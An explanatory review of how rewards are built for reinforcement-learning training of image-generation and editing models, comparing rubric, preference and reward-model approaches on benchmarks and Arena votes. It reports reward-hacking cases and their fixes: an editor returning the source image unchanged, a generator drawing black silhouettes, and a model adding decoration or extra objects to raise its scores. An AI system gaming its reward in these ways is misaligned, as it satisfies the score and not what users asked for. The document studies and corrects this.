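*RubricRL* computes the whole reward from a checklist. For each prompt, a language model, o4-mini, proposes criteria several times and then picks the ten most important, which can cover realism and aesthetics as well as the requested content. It then scores the image 0 or 1 on each criterion, and the reward is the average.

Feng and colleagues trained four image models with this reward and compared it with six other rewards under the same training setup. The main test was GenEval, which scores images with an object detector rather than the judge used in training.

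| Image model | GenEval before training | Best of the other rewards | *RubricRL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3, 3.8 billion parameters | 0.762 | 0.809 | 0.847 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.524 | 0.573 | 0.601 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.841 | 0.854 | 0.909 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.812 | 0.852 | 0.897 |

The advantage was smaller on the longer prompts of DPG-Bench. Qwen-Image scored 86.2 there with *RubricRL* and 86.0 with the best alternative.

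Human annotators agreed with 94.8 percent of o4-mini's judgements, but training didn't improve the smallest model's counting. Feng and colleagues attribute this to miscounting by o4-mini, especially in poor images. That can't be the whole explanation, because o4-mini could evidently recognise some of the better counts. When it selected the better half of eight images from the untrained model, the counting score rose from 0.25 to 0.375.

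*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) derives its criteria from human preferences. A language model is given two images, along with which one people chose, and writes criteria that explain the choice. A second step checks whether a judge using those criteria would choose the same image, and revises or discards them if not. The model then combines the remaining criteria into one rubric for the task. During training, the judge uses this rubric to choose between two new images. The chosen image gets a fixed reward and the other gets a fixed penalty.

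The rubric improved judges' agreement with people by 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points. It also made image order matter less. The gap between results in the two orders fell from 30–35 points to 9–10 when the rubric drew on human choices, but only to 28–32 when the judge wrote criteria without examples. Training with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge raised FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.80. It also raised the GEdit-Bench score of Qwen-Image-Edit, an image-editing model, from 7.54 to 7.85 out of 10.

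These headline gains are measured against the models before training, so they don't show how much the models would have improved with the same judge but no rubric. The GenEval result also can't be compared directly with *RubricRL*'s, because FLUX.1-dev starts at 0.66 in one paper and 0.81 in the other. Feng and colleagues rewrote the test prompts, which probably explains the difference.

A fixed reward for winning also ignores the margin, so a barely noticeable improvement counts as much as a large one.

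### Rewards for edits

A reward for edits depends on the judge detecting small differences from the source image, and open general models do this badly. In tests for *EditScore*, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the largest open model tested, gave the more consistent edit a higher score in only 43.5 percent of pairs. GPT-5 did so in 66.9 percent, but calling a commercial model for every training image is expensive. The researchers therefore trained smaller models on GPT-4.1's ratings, using *VIEScore*'s two dimensions.

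Averaging four ratings of each edit from the trained scorer raised the 7-billion-parameter version's accuracy on overall quality from 65.9 to 72.7 percent, and on consistency from 59.1 to 72.0 percent. Averaging reduces noise and breaks ties, which count as mistakes in this test and provide no signal in training. Using a scale of 0 to 25 instead of 0 to 10 also helped, perhaps because it too reduces ties.

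The table shows what happened when the researchers trained the editor OmniGen2 with different rewards.

| Reward | GEdit-Bench (out of 10) | ImgEdit (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 6.28 | 3.40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.22 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 6.42 | 3.60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.73 | 3.66 |
| *EditScore*, 7 billion parameters, four ratings | 6.68 | 3.63 |

The small judge failed to provide an effective signal. The 72-billion-parameter judge produced a modest gain on GEdit-Bench and nearly matched *EditScore* on ImgEdit, although *EditScore* describes it as failing too. The large judge's bigger problem was unstable training.

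The researchers also argue that the spread of a reward can matter more than its accuracy. GPT-5 is a more accurate judge than GPT-4.1, but a scorer trained on GPT-4.1's ratings gave more varied scores than one trained on GPT-5's and led to a slightly better editor (6.38 against 6.29). However, the two trained scorers were almost equally accurate, at 63.7 and 63.8 percent, so the experiment can't show that spread matters more than accuracy. Stretching every score by the same factor wouldn't help when training divides by the group's standard deviation, so the extra spread may again have helped by reducing ties.

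Training can fail even with an accurate scorer if the formula that combines its scores is wrong. *Trust Your Critic* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen-Image-Edit with FIRM, a reward model that scores how well an edit carries out the instruction ("execution") and how well it preserves the rest of the image. To build FIRM's training data, the researchers had a general model describe the differences between the source and edited images before scoring, because it was better at finding differences than at judging them.

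At first, the execution and consistency scores had equal weight, and the editor learned to return the source image almost unchanged. On a scale from 0 to 1, an untouched image gets 0 for execution and 1 for consistency, an average of 0.5. An attempted edit that gets 0.5 for execution and 0.4 for consistency averages 0.45, so training favours leaving the image unchanged. On GEdit-Bench, the semantic consistency score fell from 8.15 to 0.94, while perceptual quality rose from 7.86 to 8.71.

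Their solution was to multiply:

reward = execution × (0.6 + 0.4 × consistency)

The untouched image now gets 0 and the attempted edit gets 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.16) = 0.38. Training with this formula raised the editor's overall score on GEdit-Bench from 7.54 to 7.84, whereas equal weights lowered it to 1.06. The choice of scorer mattered much less, since replacing FIRM with an untrained Qwen3-VL-8B still gave 7.69.

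Image generation needed a similar fix. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded only instruction following, the model responded to short prompts that named only an object with a black silhouette of it, which technically satisfied the prompt. They multiplied the score by a term that depends on quality, and the trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium rose from 0.52 to 0.77 on GenEval.

Other papers try to prevent unwanted changes. *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026) uses separate rewards to discourage missed edits and unrequested changes, which cut pixel changes outside the edited region by 8.4 percent. *VibeEdit* (2026) adds a pixel-based penalty to a yes/no rubric, because the judge's answers can miss low-level changes.

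### Arena's experiment

In October 2026, Ban and colleagues published the most direct comparison of preference and rubric rewards. They trained FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter image model, on 10,000 prompts from Arena's users, making 24 images per prompt. Three scores contributed to the reward:

- **Preference:** A Bradley–Terry reward model learned from about 5 million Arena votes between images from more than 100 models.
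- **Faithfulness:** A judge, Qwen3.6-27B, answered a checklist averaging 18 questions per prompt about the requested content.
- **Constraints:** The same judge checked for things that shouldn't be there, such as scenery behind a logo that was meant to have no background.

The constraint score counted only for strict prompts. For example, "top down pixel trader space ship with no background" is strict, while "cat in red moccasins" is not, because the image could also include a room or a garden. A language model labeled the prompts as strict or not, and its labels matched those of two of the researchers for 89.5 percent of a sample of 400. As in the earlier study, the researchers put the scores on a common scale and added them with equal weights.

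Gemini 3.5 Flash compared each trained model's images with the original model's on 1,000 other Arena prompts. It judged every pair in both orders, and if the two verdicts differed, that counted as half a win, so a win rate of 0.5 means no overall improvement. The table also shows results with GPT-5.4 as the judge and results on 791 prompts from Multimodal RewardBench 2.

| Reward used in training | Gemini | GPT-5.4 | Outside prompts |
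|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 0.507 | 0.417 | 0.527 |
| Faithfulness only | 0.366 | 0.367 | 0.336 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.556 |
| Both, with constraints for every prompt | 0.605 | 0.556 | 0.499 |
| Both, with constraints for strict prompts | 0.642 | 0.561 | 0.563 |
| As above, with vetoes for two defects | 0.635 | 0.567 | 0.563 |
| As above, but rewarding images without the defects | 0.526 | 0.473 | 0.467 |
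| Merged model | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.601 |

Training on either score alone gave poor results. When trained only on preference, the model added generic decoration and left out requested content, and its preference score kept rising after the images had stopped improving. Training only on faithfulness made the images lose detail and sometimes the requested style or scenery.

Using both scores worked much better, though the model sometimes added objects to satisfy the checklist. One prompt asked for toys formed only from the steam above a cup of tea, and the model also put a solid wooden horse on the table. Applying constraints to every prompt removed some of these additions but could also leave the background plain white.

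The benefit of restricting constraints to strict prompts is less certain than it appears from the Gemini column. Adding them raised the win rate by 5.3 percentage points with Gemini as the judge, but by only 0.4 points with GPT-5.4 and 0.7 on the outside prompts. GPT-5.4 is the more independent judge, because Gemini models wrote the faithfulness and constraint questions. However, when PickScore replaced Arena's reward model, the gain with GPT-5.4 as the judge was 7.4 points. Ban and colleagues suggest that the gain on the outside prompts was small because those prompts are simpler and leave less room for improvement.

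More votes improved the reward model, with diminishing returns. When preference, faithfulness and constraints were all used, the win rate was 0.537 with a reward model trained on 10,000 votes, 0.607 with 100,000, 0.611 with 500,000 and 0.642 with the full set.

### Garbled text and unwanted photographs

Ban and colleagues then examined 205 cases in which the model trained with strict-prompt constraints had failed, and found two recurring defects. The model added unrequested, garbled text, such as strings of letters on a napkin, and it tended towards photorealism even when the prompt named another style. Given a prompt for an image in the style of the children's illustrator Elsa Beskow, it produced something close to a photograph.

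Each defect has its own detector question. The judge looks for garbled text in a single image. It checks for excessive photorealism by comparing the new image with one from the original model, since that is hard to judge without a reference. The photorealism check applies only if the prompt asks for a style other than photography.

If either detector finds its defect, a veto cancels any positive preference score:

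preference score after a veto = min(preference score, 0)

Suppose an image scores +1.5 for preference and +0.5 for faithfulness, but has gibberish on a shop window. The veto reduces its total from 2.0 to 0.5. If its preference score were −0.8, the veto would not change that score. An image without the defect gets no bonus.

When the researchers instead added the detector result as another reward, the win rate fell from 0.635 to 0.526. With an added reward, the model can raise its score by avoiding text and photographic detail, even if the image gets worse in other ways. A veto only lets an image without the defects keep its preference score.

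The vetoes didn't raise the overall win rate, which had been 0.642 without them. They did change which comparisons the model won, and clean text accounted for 9 percent of its wins, up from 3 percent. The model trained with vetoes had 234 clear losses to the original model and the one trained without them had 204, but only 92 were on the same prompts. Ban and colleagues therefore averaged the changes that training had made to the two models' weights, and the merged model reached 0.660. Merging two checkpoints (saved stages of training) from the veto run gave 0.644, so combining different rewards may have helped a little.

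### What voters thought

Ban and colleagues also entered the merged model in Arena's live, blind votes, where it scored 1202 ± 13, compared with 1133 ± 14 for the original FLUX.2-dev. The 69-point gain implies that voters would prefer the trained model's image about 60 percent of the time. That rate falls between the estimates from GPT-5.4 (57 percent) and Gemini (66 percent), and is the best evidence that the improvement wasn't limited to automatic judges' scores.

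The votes support the recipe as a whole more than its individual parts. People didn't vote on the versions trained with one reward or with the detector as a bonus. The version with constraints but no vetoes scored 1190 in the votes, and the 12-point gain from adding vetoes and merging is within the margin of error. The reward model had also learned from Arena votes, so the result shows that the images pleased the same kind of voters, but it is weaker evidence that they followed long prompts more exactly.

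A second image model, Ideogram-4, improved by about 20 points, to 1224 ± 13, when trained with an extra reward for correct lettering. The version trained on preference and faithfulness had a win rate of 0.401 with Gemini as the automatic judge and 0.579 with GPT-5.4, so training appeared to help only when GPT-5.4 was the judge.

The researchers trained each version from a single random seed, so their confidence intervals, about 2.5 points either way, account for the choice of test prompts but not for random variation between training runs. They also used the judge to pick the best of five checkpoints on the same 1,000 prompts used for the reported results, which probably inflates the win rates slightly. Neither problem is likely to explain the large differences, such as the one between faithfulness alone and the combined reward, but either could explain a gap of two or three points.

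### Different scores, different failures

The preference score rewarded attractive images that left things out, while the checklist rewarded complete images that looked worse. An image that gets an undeservedly high score from one therefore often gains little from the other. This is a better reason to combine them than agreement with human judgments on a benchmark, because training can produce kinds of images that the benchmark doesn't contain.

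Training on written criteria alone may still work, despite the poor result for faithfulness alone. Arena's faithfulness questions covered only what the prompt asked for, whereas *RubricRL*'s criteria could include realism and aesthetics. In a study with 100 prompts, people chose images from the model trained with *RubricRL* more often than those from models trained with the other rewards. But *RubricRL*'s main benchmarks measure alignment, so they could miss a loss of detail like the one at Arena. Comparing a broad checklist with Arena's combined reward on the same image model would help show whether written criteria are enough.

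Fixed dimensions worked well as rewards for edits. FIRM, which uses two fixed dimensions, and *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, which draws its criteria from preferences, brought the same editor to almost the same GEdit-Bench score (7.84 and 7.85). With only two dimensions, the reward formula has to prevent the editor from getting a high reward by doing well on the easier one alone.

Combining five million votes with thousands of checklist questions didn't prevent garbled text, and the researchers found the pattern by examining failed images. Written criteria then made it easier to respond, because each detector needed only a new question.
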